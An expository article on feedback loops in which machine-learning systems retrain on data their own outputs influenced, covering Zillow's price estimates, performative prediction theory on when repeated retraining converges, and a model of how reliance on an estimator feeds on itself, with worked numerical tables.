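# Runaway and stable equilibria in algorithms that learn from data they helped to create

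## How an algorithm comes to learn from its own effects

Many machine-learning systems produce estimates that people act on, and the companies or agencies running them later train them on records of what those people did. Such a system therefore learns partly from its own effects. This is a feedback loop, and the records whose content or selection the system has influenced are induced data. Over many rounds of training, the loop may settle, drift or run to an extreme, depending largely on how strongly the system influences the data.

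An algorithm that estimates house prices can learn from its own effects. Zillow, an American property site, displays an estimated value, the Zestimate, for homes on its pages. An owner who is about to sell already has some idea of what her house is worth, from an agent or from what neighbours' houses sold for. She looks up the Zestimate and moves her asking price some way towards it. Buyers see the same figure when they decide what to offer. After the house sells, the company includes the sale in the data when it next fits its model. The new model then values other homes, so the next owner sees an estimate slightly influenced by the earlier one.

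Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, built a mathematical model of this loop on two assumptions. The first is that buyers and sellers give the displayed estimate some weight. This weight, called reliance (w), ranges from 0 to 1. They put it at 0.15 on average for Zillow, so a displayed figure $10,000 higher adds about $1,500 to the expected sale price. The second assumption is that the company retrains the model on data gathered since its last deployment, then deploys the new version. The loop needs both links. If experts wrote the pricing rules by hand, sale prices would not affect the estimate, and if the company trained the model mainly on old sales, new prices would affect it too slowly to matter. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, which also concerns Zillow, provides further field evidence for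 both links.

### Three routes into the data

In the housing case, the output changes the outcome itself, which is the price at which the house sells. An output can also determine which outcomes people observe. When a police department sends patrols where its model forecasts crime, officers record the crimes they come across, while streets without patrols contribute few records however much crime occurs there. The records can therefore change even if the amount of crime does not. An output can also become a training example directly, as when a language model writes a web page and a developer downloads it while collecting text for the next model.

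The damage to the data therefore differs in each case. A sale price that followed an estimate accurately records the sale, but the estimate helped shape that sale. The police records may each be accurate but misleading as a collection. Machine-written text need not be a record of anything.

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sorted loops more finely, into five kinds, according to which stage of the decision process the decision affects. They checked the classification against 24 papers, many of them about fairness. Lending can involve all five kinds at once. A loan may change a borrower's real capacity to repay (the individual loop). Repaying it raises the borrower's credit score, which is a measurement of that capacity (the feature loop). A borrower whom the model rates as risky may be charged a higher interest rate,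 which can make default more likely (the outcome loop). The bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid (the "ML model" loop), and people from a group that it often refuses may stop applying (the sampling loop). The first three loops change what is recorded about a person, while the last two change whose records are available for training. The scheme has no separate class for training examples generated by a model.

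### Equilibrium and stability

Whatever the route, one can describe the loop as a dynamical system. Let x be the estimate now on display for a typical house, in thousands of dollars. This is the state, the quantity one must know in order to work out the next round. The update rule turns it into the next state, and the simplest useful rule is

x(next) = s + b·x

The stable signal, s, is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the deployed model. The feedback strength, b, is how far the next fitted estimate moves when the deployed estimate moves by one unit. If sellers put weight w on the deployed estimate and weight 1 − w on the true value v, and the new model reproduces sale prices exactly, then s = (1 − w)·v and b = w. In practice, b also depends on how closely the new model follows recent sales, so it usually differs from w.

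An equilibrium is a state that retraining leaves unchanged on average. Setting x(next) equal to x gives s/(1 − b), provided that b is not 1. Subtract that value from both sides of the rule and it turns out that every round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by b. The runs below all start at 120, with s chosen so that the equilibrium is 100 each time. (The negative s has no meaning for houses; it only makes the columns comparable.)

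| Round | b = 0.5, s = 50 | b = 1.1, s = −10 | b = −0.5, s = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 1 | 110 | 122 | 90 |
| 2 | 105 | 124.2 | 105 |
| 3 | 102.5 | 126.6 | 97.5 |
| 4 | 101.3 | 129.3 | 101.3 |
| 5 | 100.6 | 132.2 | 99.4 |

With b at 0.5, the overestimate halves each round. With b at −0.5, it also halves but changes sign each time. In both cases the equilibrium is stable, meaning the system returns to it after a small disturbance. With b at 1.1, 100 is still an equilibrium, because an estimate of exactly 100 would stay there, but an estimate that starts anywhere else moves away from it. The estimate rises slowly at first and reaches about 2,450 by round 50. If it started at 80, it would fall instead.

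The condition for stability is therefore that b lies between −1 and 1. At b = 1, the estimate shifts by s every round, so it stays where it is if s is zero. The rule leaves out the sampling error of each retraining, which matters most near b = 1. Researchers in performative prediction, the theory of models that change their own data, have proved a similar condition for models with many parameters.

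Engineers call feedback positive when it reinforces a disturbance (b above zero) and negative when it counteracts one (b below zero). The terms don't mean good and bad, though people who write about algorithms sometimes use them that way. Pagan and colleagues mention a loop in which prison reduces people's access to finance and so leads to more reoffending. The paper they cite calls this loop negative, but it is positive in the engineer's sense.

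The sign of b does not determine stability either. The run with b = 0.5 has positive feedback and still settles. Pagan and colleagues write that positive feedback guarantees instability only in linear systems, but even this is too strong. The rule above is linear, and with positive feedback it is unstable only when b is greater than 1. They are right that in nonlinear systems even strong reinforcement can end at a steady state, because the effect saturates.

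Negative feedback fails when the correction overshoots. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives traffic forecasts as an example of predictions that defeat themselves. A service reports that a road is quiet, drivers switch to it, and the road fills. Later forecasts can converge on the truth if only some drivers switch, but not if too many do. With b = −1.2 and s = 220, the equilibrium is again 100, but starting at 120 leads to 76, 129, 65 and then 141, and the swings keep widening.

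### Forms of runaway

Runaway is self-reinforcing movement away from a moderate state. The middle column of the table shows the simplest form, growth without bound. Few real quantities can grow indefinitely, since house buyers, for example, run out of money. Many of the quantities that matter in a loop also have a fixed maximum, such as a share of patrols, which cannot exceed 100%. In that case, the runaway ends in concentration on one option. The department sends every patrol to a single district, gets all its crime records from that district, and no longer has any data that could lead it to patrol anywhere else.

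Reliance also has a ceiling, at w = 1, and Malik and Manzoor are concerned with this total reliance. In their model, a mistaken estimate affects a home's sale price but then fades, because sellers also have other information, so the price of a single home does not run away. Mistakes on different homes are unrelated, so no bubble forms. Confidence in the estimates does grow, however. As sellers follow the estimates more closely, sale prices land nearer to them and the algorithm's measured error falls. As the published error falls, sellers follow the estimates more closely still. Left unchecked, this ends with buyers and sellers relying wholly on the estimates, and with prices that have no connection to what the homes would have been worth without them. In the simple rule, w = 1 makes s equal to 0 and b equal to 1, so any estimate confirms itself, and the algorithm would look highly accurate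 to someone who checked it only against sale prices.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The worry is much older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an economic forecast published with any authority would change the activity it described, so accurate forecasting of this kind was impossible. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1948), describes forecasts that make themselves true. In its parable, depositors hear a false rumour that a sound bank is insolvent, rush to withdraw their money, and so ruin it. The prophet can then cite the outcome as proof that he was right. Merton named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", but only in a footnote. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, answered Morgenstern by proving that a correct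 public forecast can exist. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the argument for a single forecast p between 0 and 1. Let R(p) be the outcome when the forecaster publishes p. R(0) cannot be below 0 and R(1) cannot be above 1, so if R has no jumps, there must be some p for which R(p) = p, and publishing that forecast makes it come true.

This shows that an equilibrium exists but not that it is stable. The philosopher Roger Buck had explained a correct public forecast as the value on which a series of forecasts converges, each adjusted for the public's reaction to the one before. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood their theorem. Revised forecasts need not converge on the equilibrium. If the slope of R at the meeting point is above 1 or below −1, a forecaster who keeps republishing the last outcome moves away from the correct forecast. Finding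 the point by calculation is no easier. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster would have to know all of R, including how far people will believe the forecast.

### Stable and wrong

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, has since removed much of that difficulty. He proved that a learner can always find, from a manageable amount of data, forecasts that match on average the outcomes they cause, even where R jumps. He also showed that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose that an event happens with exactly the probability the forecaster announces. A forecaster who always announces 50% is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens half the time, but has the highest expected squared error of any forecast. A forecaster who always announces 100%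 is never wrong. The first forecaster will still never find a reason in the data to change, because 50% is the best possible forecast for the events that announcing 50% produces. A model that is optimal for the data its own deployment produces is called performatively stable.

More ordinary errors can also persist at a stable equilibrium, and the loop can enlarge them. Suppose houses are worth 100, b is 0.5, and a flaw in the company's data adds 5 to the estimate at each retraining. The rule becomes x(next) = 55 + 0.5x, and the equilibrium is 110, so the loop has doubled the error from 5 to 10. At b = 0.9 it would multiply the error by ten, and the estimate would still return to its wrong value after every disturbance.

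Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommendation platform with 1,000 users from two groups and found that feedback could lead to either a good or a bad equilibrium. In one simulation, users who got no recommendation left, and new users were more likely to come from whichever group was already larger. The group with less interest in the recommended item shrank from 504 members to 89 over 10,000 steps and stayed at that level. In another simulation, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest, but new clicks corrected its records, and the bias had almost disappeared after 50,000 steps.

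Theory, simulation and experiments are each limited in what they can show about real markets. Theory supplies conditions, such as b between −1 and 1, that hold for every system meeting its assumptions, but it can't establish whether a given housing market meets those assumptions. Simulation can follow several interacting loops that are too complex to solve with algebra. However, the modeller has to specify every reaction, and Pagan and colleagues complain that proposed remedies often depend on ad hoc assumptions of this sort. In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign who sees which estimate to measure its effect, but usually over few rounds and with less at stake than in a house sale.

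Field observation captures decisions with real stakes, but it cannot show what the homes would have sold for without the estimate. Independent data, meaning outcomes recorded without the algorithm's influence, would fill that gap, and could come from a randomised holdout, for example. The researchers who studied Zillow lacked such data, so they used the company's updates to its algorithm as outside shocks to the displayed estimate. This method can isolate one link of the loop, but it does not show where the loop ends up. Malik and Manzoor acknowledge this limit, saying that their measurements support their model's assumptions but do not confirm its mechanism or findings.

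## Theory: when repeated retraining settles

The rule x(next) = s + b·x describes a single number. A real pricing model has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and deploying it can change both which homes come up for sale and their sale prices. Theorists have worked out when repeated retraining still settles in this wider setting. Their simplest results assume unlimited data in every round, so there is no sampling error and each new model is the best possible fit to the data that the previous one produced.

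### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) founded the field with *Performative Prediction*. They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once θ is in use. The function D is called the distribution map. For a house-price model, D(θ) describes the homes that sell, and the prices they sell for, when owners and buyers see the estimates that θ produces. D depends only on the current θ, so the environment responds to each model as if it were the first one deployed, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. That leaves out, for example, sellers who stop trusting the estimates after a bad year.

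A loss function, such as the commonly used squared error, scores each prediction against the outcome, and lower scores are better. The performative risk of a model θ is its average loss on D(θ), the data that its own deployment produces. The model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ). It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce.

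An example from the 2020 paper, with numbers filled in, shows how the stable forecast can differ from the optimal one. Suppose that an event would happen to 70% of a group if the forecast were 50%, and that each 10 points added to the forecast raise the real chance by 2.5 points. The stable forecast is 76.7%, because announcing it makes the event happen 76.7% of the time. The optimal forecast is 90%. Announcing it raises the real chance only to 80%, so the forecast is too high, but its expected squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable forecast. The error is lower because the exaggerated forecast moves the real chance closer to 100%, and outcomes that are nearer to certain are easier to predict.

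Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "learning" for reducing loss by fitting the data as they are, and "steering" for reducing it by changing the data into something easier to predict. Retraining reduces loss only by learning. If the forecaster who announces 90% refits the model to the new data, the forecast falls to 80%, and further rounds bring it back to 76.7%.

Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. A company can collect data under its current model, fit the best alternative to those data, and see whether the alternative does better. To check optimality, it would need to know what the data would have looked like under models it never deployed.

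### The contraction condition

The main theorem of the 2020 paper gives a condition under which retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. It involves three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the parameters move by one unit, where "how far" means the average distance one would have to shift the probability to turn one distribution into the other. The strong convexity, γ, is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, like the steepness of a bowl. The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Retraining converges if

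ε < γ/β

The proof compares two models, θ and φ. Deploy each, retrain on the data it produces, and call the results G(θ) and G(φ). At G(φ), the loss on φ's data is at its minimum, so its slope is zero. The data from θ differ from those by at most ε times the distance between θ and φ, so at the same point the slope of the loss on θ's data is at most εβ times that distance. But strong convexity means that the slope at any point is at least γ times the distance to the minimum, which for θ's data is at G(θ). Putting the two limits together gives

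γ·|G(θ) − G(φ)| ≤ εβ·|θ − φ|

One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, retraining is a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves exactly one model unchanged. Every other model moves closer to that one each round. At a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold, while at 0.9 it takes 44 rounds to reduce the distance to 1% of its starting value.

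The ratio corresponds to b. With one parameter and squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is the size of b, so the theorem reduces to the earlier condition that b lies between −1 and 1. In larger models the ratio is only an upper limit on the feedback, so retraining may settle even when the ratio exceeds 1.

Perdomo and colleagues also tried the idea on real credit records with simulated applicants, who altered their financial details to get a better score. When applicants could alter two features, retraining converged to a model near the optimum if they responded weakly and oscillated if they responded strongly. Because the researchers assumed how applicants would respond, the exercise illustrates the theorem but doesn't test it on a lending market.

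### What goes wrong without the conditions

The paper gives a counterexample for each condition. In the simplest, which concerns sensitivity, the outcome is 1 + εθ and the loss is squared error. This is the one-number rule with s = 1 and b = ε, which has no equilibrium at b = 1 and diverges when b > 1.

Strong convexity matters even when the data barely respond. Suppose the loss is a straight line in θ instead of a bowl, and θ must lie between −1 and 1. The lowest point is then always at one end of the range. In the counterexample, deploying any positive θ tilts the line so that the best response is −1, and deploying −1 tilts it back so that the best response is 1. Even a tiny tilt is enough to make the model jump between the two ends forever. Retraining can jump back and forth in the same way if the loss is a bowl with a sharp kink, and so not smooth.

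Retraining can also fail to settle when a small change in the forecast makes the outcome jump. Suppose the outcome is 1 when the forecast is at most ½ and 0 when it is higher. A forecaster who refits to the latest outcome announces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and no stable forecast exists. Decision-makers create jumps like this when they act on a cutoff, such as when schools give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below some figure.

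These counterexamples prove that no condition can simply be dropped from the theorem. A system that violates one may still settle, however, and other conditions can replace the original ones. This matters for neural networks, whose loss, as a function of their parameters, has many dips rather than one. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) assumes that the data respond to a model's predictions and not to its internal parameters. This is realistic, since a house seller, for example, sees only the estimate. The loss then needs to be bowl-shaped only as a function of the predictions, as squared error is. The paper also requires a stricter limit on how the data may respond. In particular, any kind of case that can occur under one model must be able to occur under every other.

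### Converging on the worst model

Even when the contraction condition holds, retraining may settle on a bad model. The 2020 paper proved that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. But L can be so large that every model under consideration falls within that distance.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a case of this kind, which is restated here with a shop in place of their symbols. The shop's profit is its advertising times the public's interest, minus half the square of its advertising. Interest is always 0.75 times the advertising, but the shop doesn't know this and treats interest as fixed. Suppose it starts by spending 4, the most it can afford. Interest is 3 and profit is 4. The best budget for an interest of 3 is 3, so the shop cuts back. Interest and profit both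 fall to 2.25, so the shop cuts back again. The contraction ratio is 0.75, so the process converges to no advertising, no interest and no profit. The shop began at the optimum and each adjustment reduced its profit, yet at the end its data give it no reason to advertise.

In the example this happens whenever ε is between γ/2β and γ/β. Miller and colleagues proved that when ε is below γ/2β, and given a further condition on how the data respond, performative risk is itself bowl-shaped, so a learner can search for the optimum directly. Unlike retraining, this search anticipates the response by trying out models or estimating the distribution map.

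### Strong feedback with a penalty

A theorem about small effects is of little use to a company whose model has a large effect on its data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, took up this case by assuming that when the deployed prediction for some kind of case is f, the average outcome is s + b·f. His example is a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video. The stable signal s reflects the video's quality, and b·f is the watch time the video gains because the platform gives prominent places to videos with high predictions.

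The platform fits its new model by squared error plus a penalty of δ times the square of the prediction. Engineers call such a penalty regularisation, and normally use it to keep a model from fitting the noise in a small sample. With unlimited data there is no such noise, and the penalty does a different job. Write m for the average outcome, s + b·f. The new prediction a has to minimise (a − m)² + δa². Setting the derivative, 2(a − m) + 2δa, to zero gives a = m/(1 + δ), and so

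f(next) = (s + b·f)/(1 + δ)

The equilibrium is s/(1 + δ − b), and each round multiplies the prediction's distance from it by b/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges whenever the absolute value of b is below 1 + δ, and the platform can choose δ. The three runs below use s = 1 and start from a prediction of zero.

| Round | b = 0.9, δ = 0 | b = 1.1, δ = 0 | b = 1.1, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
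| 2 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 15.9 | 2.39 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 57.3 | 2.49 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 1,164 | 2.50 |
| Limit | 10 | none | 2.5 |

The first two columns look similar for the first few rounds, although one converges to 10 and the other grows without limit. In the last column, the penalty makes a process that would otherwise run away settle almost completely within 20 rounds.

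### How far retraining finds the stable signal

Hardt concludes that retraining finds the stable signal even when the model's own influence is far larger. In his example, clicks on a platform depend 90% on the display ranking and 10% on the quality of the item, yet retraining settles on quality. If quality is q, then s = 0.1q and b = 0.9, so the equilibrium without a penalty is 0.1q/(1 − 0.9) = q. However, because b is below 1 here, the 2020 theorem already guarantees convergence in the one-number case. Hardt's result adds the case where b is 1 or more, in which "finding the signal" means something weaker.

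In the run with b = 1.1 and δ = 0.5, the signal is 1 but the predictions settle at 2.5. When the platform deploys 2.5, the average outcome is 1 + 1.1 × 2.5 = 3.75, so the model underestimates watch time by a third in that round and every later one. Without the penalty, the equilibrium is −10. Leaving aside that watch times cannot be negative, a forecast of −10 would be exactly right, since 1 + 1.1 × (−10) = −10. Retraining moves away from that equilibrium, and the penalty creates a new one with the opposite sign instead of stabilising it. Hardt states this difference explicitly and gives the factor for converting the new equilibrium into the original, (1 + δ − b)/(1 − b), which is −4 here. Using it requires knowing b, which one can in principle work out from successive models.

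The limit also depends on the penalty δ that the engineer picks. With b = 1.1, a δ of 0.2 gives a limit of 10, and a δ of 2.2 gives 0.48. But a video with twice the signal still ends up with twice the prediction, whatever the penalty, so the ranking is right. Hardt describes this as "directional, not absolute".

Even the ranking depends on the feedback strength b being the same for every video. Suppose that video A has a signal of 2 and a feedback strength of 0.2, perhaps because its audience seeks it out, while B has a signal of 1 and a feedback strength of 0.9, because people watch it mostly when it is put in front of them. Without a penalty, A settles at 2/0.8 = 2.5 and B at 1/0.1 = 10, so the worse video ranks well ahead. Hardt allows for varying feedback in his equations and notes that the limit then need not align with the signal. A penalty above 0.6 would rank A first again, but predictions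 would fall further below the real watch times. Feedback on a real platform probably varies this way, so this seems to me the most serious restriction on the result.

The theory also assumes that there is a signal. If s is zero, as when house sellers rely wholly on the estimate, a penalised model shrinks to zero (provided that b is below 1 + δ). A stable signal may still be false, because it includes any constant flaw in the company's records.

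The data must also keep covering every kind of case. Deployment can make some videos much more common in the data and others much rarer without changing the result, because the model fits each kind separately. But if a kind disappears altogether, as when police stop patrolling a district, the data no longer determine the prediction for it.

Finally, the response has to suit the loss. The derivation above uses a straight-line response and squared error. Hardt extends it to yes-or-no outcomes by letting the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of yes divided by the chance of no, follow the straight line, and by using the loss function that normally goes with log-odds. The recursion is the same, but when the model runs away, its predicted probability now approaches 100%. With s = 1 and b = 1.1, the model reaches log-odds of 6.1 by round 5, which is a probability of 99.8%, and the event does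 then happen almost every time. For other curved responses, Hardt has to build the curve into the loss, so the engineer would need to know its shape beforehand.

### Keeping the direction and discarding the size

If a platform uses its predictions only to rank videos, it can control the feedback without a penalty through normalisation. After each retraining, it rescales the whole list of predictions to a fixed length and deploys the rescaled list.

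Suppose there are two videos with stable signals 0.6 and 0.8. Measured as the square root of the sum of squares, the signal has length 1. Let b be 1.1, and let the platform start with the list (1, 0), which puts all the weight on the worse video. The first retraining gives (0.6 + 1.1, 0.8 + 0), or (1.7, 0.8), and dividing by the length gives (0.90, 0.43). The next lists are (0.78, 0.62), (0.70, 0.71) and (0.65, 0.76). The better video moves ahead in round 3, and the list continues to approach (0.6, 0.8).

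The list converges because the signal pushes in the same direction every round. Feedback acts on the whole list, but the signal adds only to the part that already points along it. Rescaling then multiplies both parts by the same factor, so the share that points elsewhere keeps falling. Writing a for the length of the signal and φ for the angle between the list and the signal, Hardt proved that each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most b/(a + b). This factor is below 1 for any positive b, however large, so the list converges unless it starts exactly opposite to the signal. Convergence may be slow. When b is a hundred times as large as a, the bound guarantees only that tan(φ/2) halves about every 70 rounds.

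Rescaling discards the size of the predictions in every round, so later rounds cannot recover it. In the example, the outcomes end up 2.1 times as large as the deployed predictions. A platform that only needs a ranking can ignore this, but normalisation is no use to a company that publishes house prices. The guarantee also assumes that feedback is equally strong for every video, or at least that feedback doesn't itself move the list's direction away from the signal's.

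### Mixtures of models

All these results restrict how the data may respond. Farina and Perdomo (2026) removed these restrictions in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* by changing what counts as an equilibrium, so their result holds even for responses with jumps.

Their result depends on the idea of regret. If a learner deploys a series of models, one per round, its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. An algorithm has no regret if the average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the data, even if an opponent chooses them after seeing each model. Several standard methods have this property for convex losses, including a form of gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each observation. Retraining on all the data gathered so far also has this property if the loss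 is strongly convex.

A mixed equilibrium is a set of models with a probability for each. For each prediction, the learner draws one of the models at random, and people respond to the model drawn. The mixture is performatively stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the pooled data that the mixture produces. Farina and Perdomo proved that giving equal probability to every model a no-regret algorithm has deployed so far produces a mixture that is stable up to an error equal to the average regret. The proof is short because the average regret already compares the deployed models with the best fixed one on data that the deployed models produced. The random variation in outcomes averages out. The way people respond needs no separate treatment, because the no-regret guarantee holds even when an opponent chooses the data.

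The forecast that defeats itself at ½ shows the difference this makes. A forecaster who refits to the latest outcome swings between 0 and 1 and is completely wrong every time. One who announces the average of all past outcomes, starting from 0, goes through 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57 and so on, approaching ½. The outcomes keep alternating, and no fixed forecast would do better on them than ½. The mixture is also optimal here, although it is always off by about a half.

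Randomising also avoids a computational obstacle. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that once εβ/γ is clearly above 1, finding a single stable model is as hard as a large class of equilibrium problems for which no efficient method is known. One version of the theorem on mixtures covers data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, as a listener's taste in music may depend on years of recommendations. Another covers several learners in one environment, such as competing navigation apps. Earlier results for that setting required the squares of the learners' contraction ratios to sum to less than 1, so they did not cover ten apps with a ratio of 0.4 each, whose squares sum to 1.6.

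Finding a very accurate stable mixture can take a long time, however. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo showed that in the worst case the number of deployments has to grow at least in proportion to the number of parameters. In that case, a company that retrains a large model once a month could not find such a mixture in a practical amount of time.

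### Why a stable mixture can still do harm

Farina and Perdomo suggest that their theorem explains why common learning methods don't produce runaway feedback. I think this claim is too strong, as the rule with s = 1 and b = 1.1 shows. The theorem requires bounded losses, so suppose the platform caps its predictions at 20. Retraining on the latest data reaches the cap in round 12. Outcomes there average 23, and the closest prediction the platform allows is 20, so the model at the cap is performatively stable even though predictions ran away until they hit the cap.

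Retraining on all past data has no regret in this example, but it only slows the movement. The predictions still reach the same cap after about 36,000 rounds. After 1,000 rounds they are at about 11 and still rising, yet no fixed prediction would have cut the average loss by even 1%, so the mixture of models is already very nearly stable by the definition.

A stable mixture of forecasts can also be as inaccurate as always forecasting 50%. Perdomo gives an example in which the real chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast matches the real chance, but a mixture of 50% and a figure just above it is stable, with an expected squared error of about 0.25. Always forecasting 0% or 100% would have an error of only 0.01, yet retraining leads away from both. A forecaster who starts at 100% sees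 the event happen 99% of the time, lowers the forecast to 99%, then to 98%, and after about 50 rounds is forecasting around 50%, which carries no information.

Optimising for accuracy would not choose between the two best forecasts in the example either. If the event being forecast is that a pupil graduates, both have exactly the same error, but 99% of pupils graduate under one and 1% under the other.

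## Theory: when reliance on an estimator feeds on itself

The results on retraining take the strength of the feedback as given. In the housing market it can change, because b depends on reliance, and reliance and measured accuracy reinforce each other. Malik and Manzoor showed that, under their assumptions, a more accurate algorithm is more likely to lead to total reliance.

### Sellers, buyers and the algorithm

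In the model, sellers' own valuations are right on average, and H is the variance of their errors. A seller who sees the estimate gives it weight w and her own valuation weight 1 − w. Buyers do much the same, though the model represents them only as a stream of offers. Sellers also learn from the offers. In the simplest version, a seller who fails to sell in the first period knows the exact range of offers from then on. The market therefore removes most of the sellers' individual errors, and the remaining variance in sale prices is only a sixth of the variance in sellers' valuations.

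The market can't remove an error that everyone shares. Malik and Manzoor illustrate this with a painting worth $100. People's private valuations lie within $20 of that amount, and after they spend some time in a room learning from each other, the painting sells for within $4 of $100. If everyone sees an estimate of $110 and gives it half the weight in their own valuation, valuations narrow to $105 ± $10 and the price to $105 ± $2. People disagree less, but their valuations and the price are now centered $5 too high.

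The algorithm sorts homes into groups with similar features and values each home at the average recent sale price in its group. The variance of its error, A, comes from changes in home values since those sales, features that the grouping ignores, and the limited number of sales in each average. The company can't observe A because it never sees a home's true value. It compares its estimates with sale prices instead.

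When people rely on the estimate, the sale price moves a fraction w of the way towards it, so only 1 − w of the gap remains. The sellers' disagreements shrink by the same factor. The measured squared error is therefore

M = (1 − w)²(A + H/6)

With no reliance, M slightly overstates the algorithm's error, because sale prices also contain some of the sellers' error. As w rises, M falls below A. Buyers and sellers see M and set their reliance by

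w(next) = H/(H + M)

If M were the algorithm's true error variance, and its errors were independent of the seller's, this weight would give the most accurate valuation. The weight is one half when the algorithm appears as accurate as a seller, and it approaches 1 as M approaches zero.

### Where reliance settles

Combining the two formulas gives two kinds of equilibrium. One is w = 1, where M is zero because every home sells at its estimate. The others have to satisfy

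w(1 − w)(A/H + 1/6) = 1

apart from a term that is negligible when each group contains many sales. Since w(1 − w) is never more than a quarter, this equation has no solution unless A is at least about 3.8 times H. In other words, the algorithm's typical error has to be almost twice the seller's. If the algorithm is any more accurate than that, total reliance is the only equilibrium.

Malik and Manzoor give an example with homes worth $1 million. Sellers are typically wrong by $10,000, and the algorithm's measured error before anyone sees the estimates is $20,000, so M starts at 4H. Reliance rises to 0.2, then to 0.28, and ends at 0.5, where the measured error has fallen to $10,000. The loop does stop short of total reliance, as they say, but only just, because an initial M of 4H is exactly the threshold. Reliance takes about 95 rounds to come within 0.01 of 0.5, and a small increase from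 there would send it to 1. If the measured error had started at $19,700, reliance would have stayed between 0.4 and 0.6 for about twenty rounds and seemed settled before rising to 1.

### How erratic prices become

The average squared difference between a home's sale price and its true value is

(1 − w)²H/6 + w²A

The error variance of sale prices is H/6 without the estimates and A with total reliance on them. If A is 2H, the algorithm is somewhat less accurate than a seller on her own, and sale prices are most accurate when w is only 0.08, because the market would have removed most of the sellers' errors anyway. Any increase in reliance beyond that makes prices less accurate, and at w = 1 their error variance is twelve times what it was without the algorithm. Sellers don't notice this because they compare the estimate with what each of them knows alone.

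Malik and Manzoor call prices at total reliance "entirely random", with no correlation to true values, but their formula shows only that prices become as inaccurate as the estimates. In the formula, errors on different homes in a group are also unrelated, so they average out. In fact, the algorithm gives every home in the group the same estimate, so if a whole neighbourhood becomes more desirable, the algorithm undervalues all of it at once. Each round then carries over a fraction w of the shared error and adds the latest change in value. At w = 0.9 the variance of the shared error builds up to about five times that of a single round's change, and at 0.99 to about fifty times. At w = 1 the estimate never moves again while true values keep changing, so prices do eventually lose all connection with them.

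They also conclude that reliance increases A itself. This conclusion rests on a term whose sign contradicts the equation they derive it from, but the term is tiny, so its sign matters little. In their model, the damage comes from giving the estimates too much weight.

Sellers may still be better off on average. When everyone agrees on a price, homes sell faster and sellers spend less on keeping them on the market. Sellers who don't mind risk gain, but cautious sellers can lose because the price they get depends on whether the algorithm happened to value their home too high or too low. Malik and Manzoor compare this to replacing slow learning in a crowd with a quick lottery. A company that buys and resells hundreds of homes is less exposed to this risk because its gains and losses average out.

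Total reliance may also be temporary. If the algorithm overvalues homes of one type in one neighbourhood for long enough, sellers will find that nobody buys at the estimated price and will stop trusting the estimates. The main model omits this loss of trust, but Malik and Manzoor simulated it separately and found cycles in which overconfidence built up and then collapsed, more severely when 90% of people used the estimates than when 40% did.

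### An illustration with two errors

A simpler model, meant only as an illustration, shows where the threshold comes from. The algorithm and the seller have independent errors with variances A and H, and the home sells for

price = w·estimate + (1 − w)·seller's valuation

Here the market removes none of the seller's error. The estimate and the price differ by 1 − w times the difference between the two valuations, so the measured squared error is (1 − w)²(A + H). People again set the next w to H/(H + measured error). With r = (A + H)/H, the rule becomes

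w(next) = 1/(1 + r(1 − w)²)

The correct weight, which makes prices as accurate as possible, is H/(A + H), or 1/r. The table shows two algorithms that both start at w = 0. The less accurate one has A = 4H, so r = 5, and the more accurate one has A = 2H, so r = 3. Measured errors are in multiples of H.

| Round | Reliance, r = 5 | Measured error, r = 5 | Reliance, r = 3 | Measured error, r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
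| 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 3.47 | 0.25 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 3.01 | 0.37 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.82 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 2.68 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.28 | 2.63 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 2.62 | 0.99 | 0.0003 |
| Limit | 0.28 | 2.62 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct weight | 0.20 | | 0.33 | |

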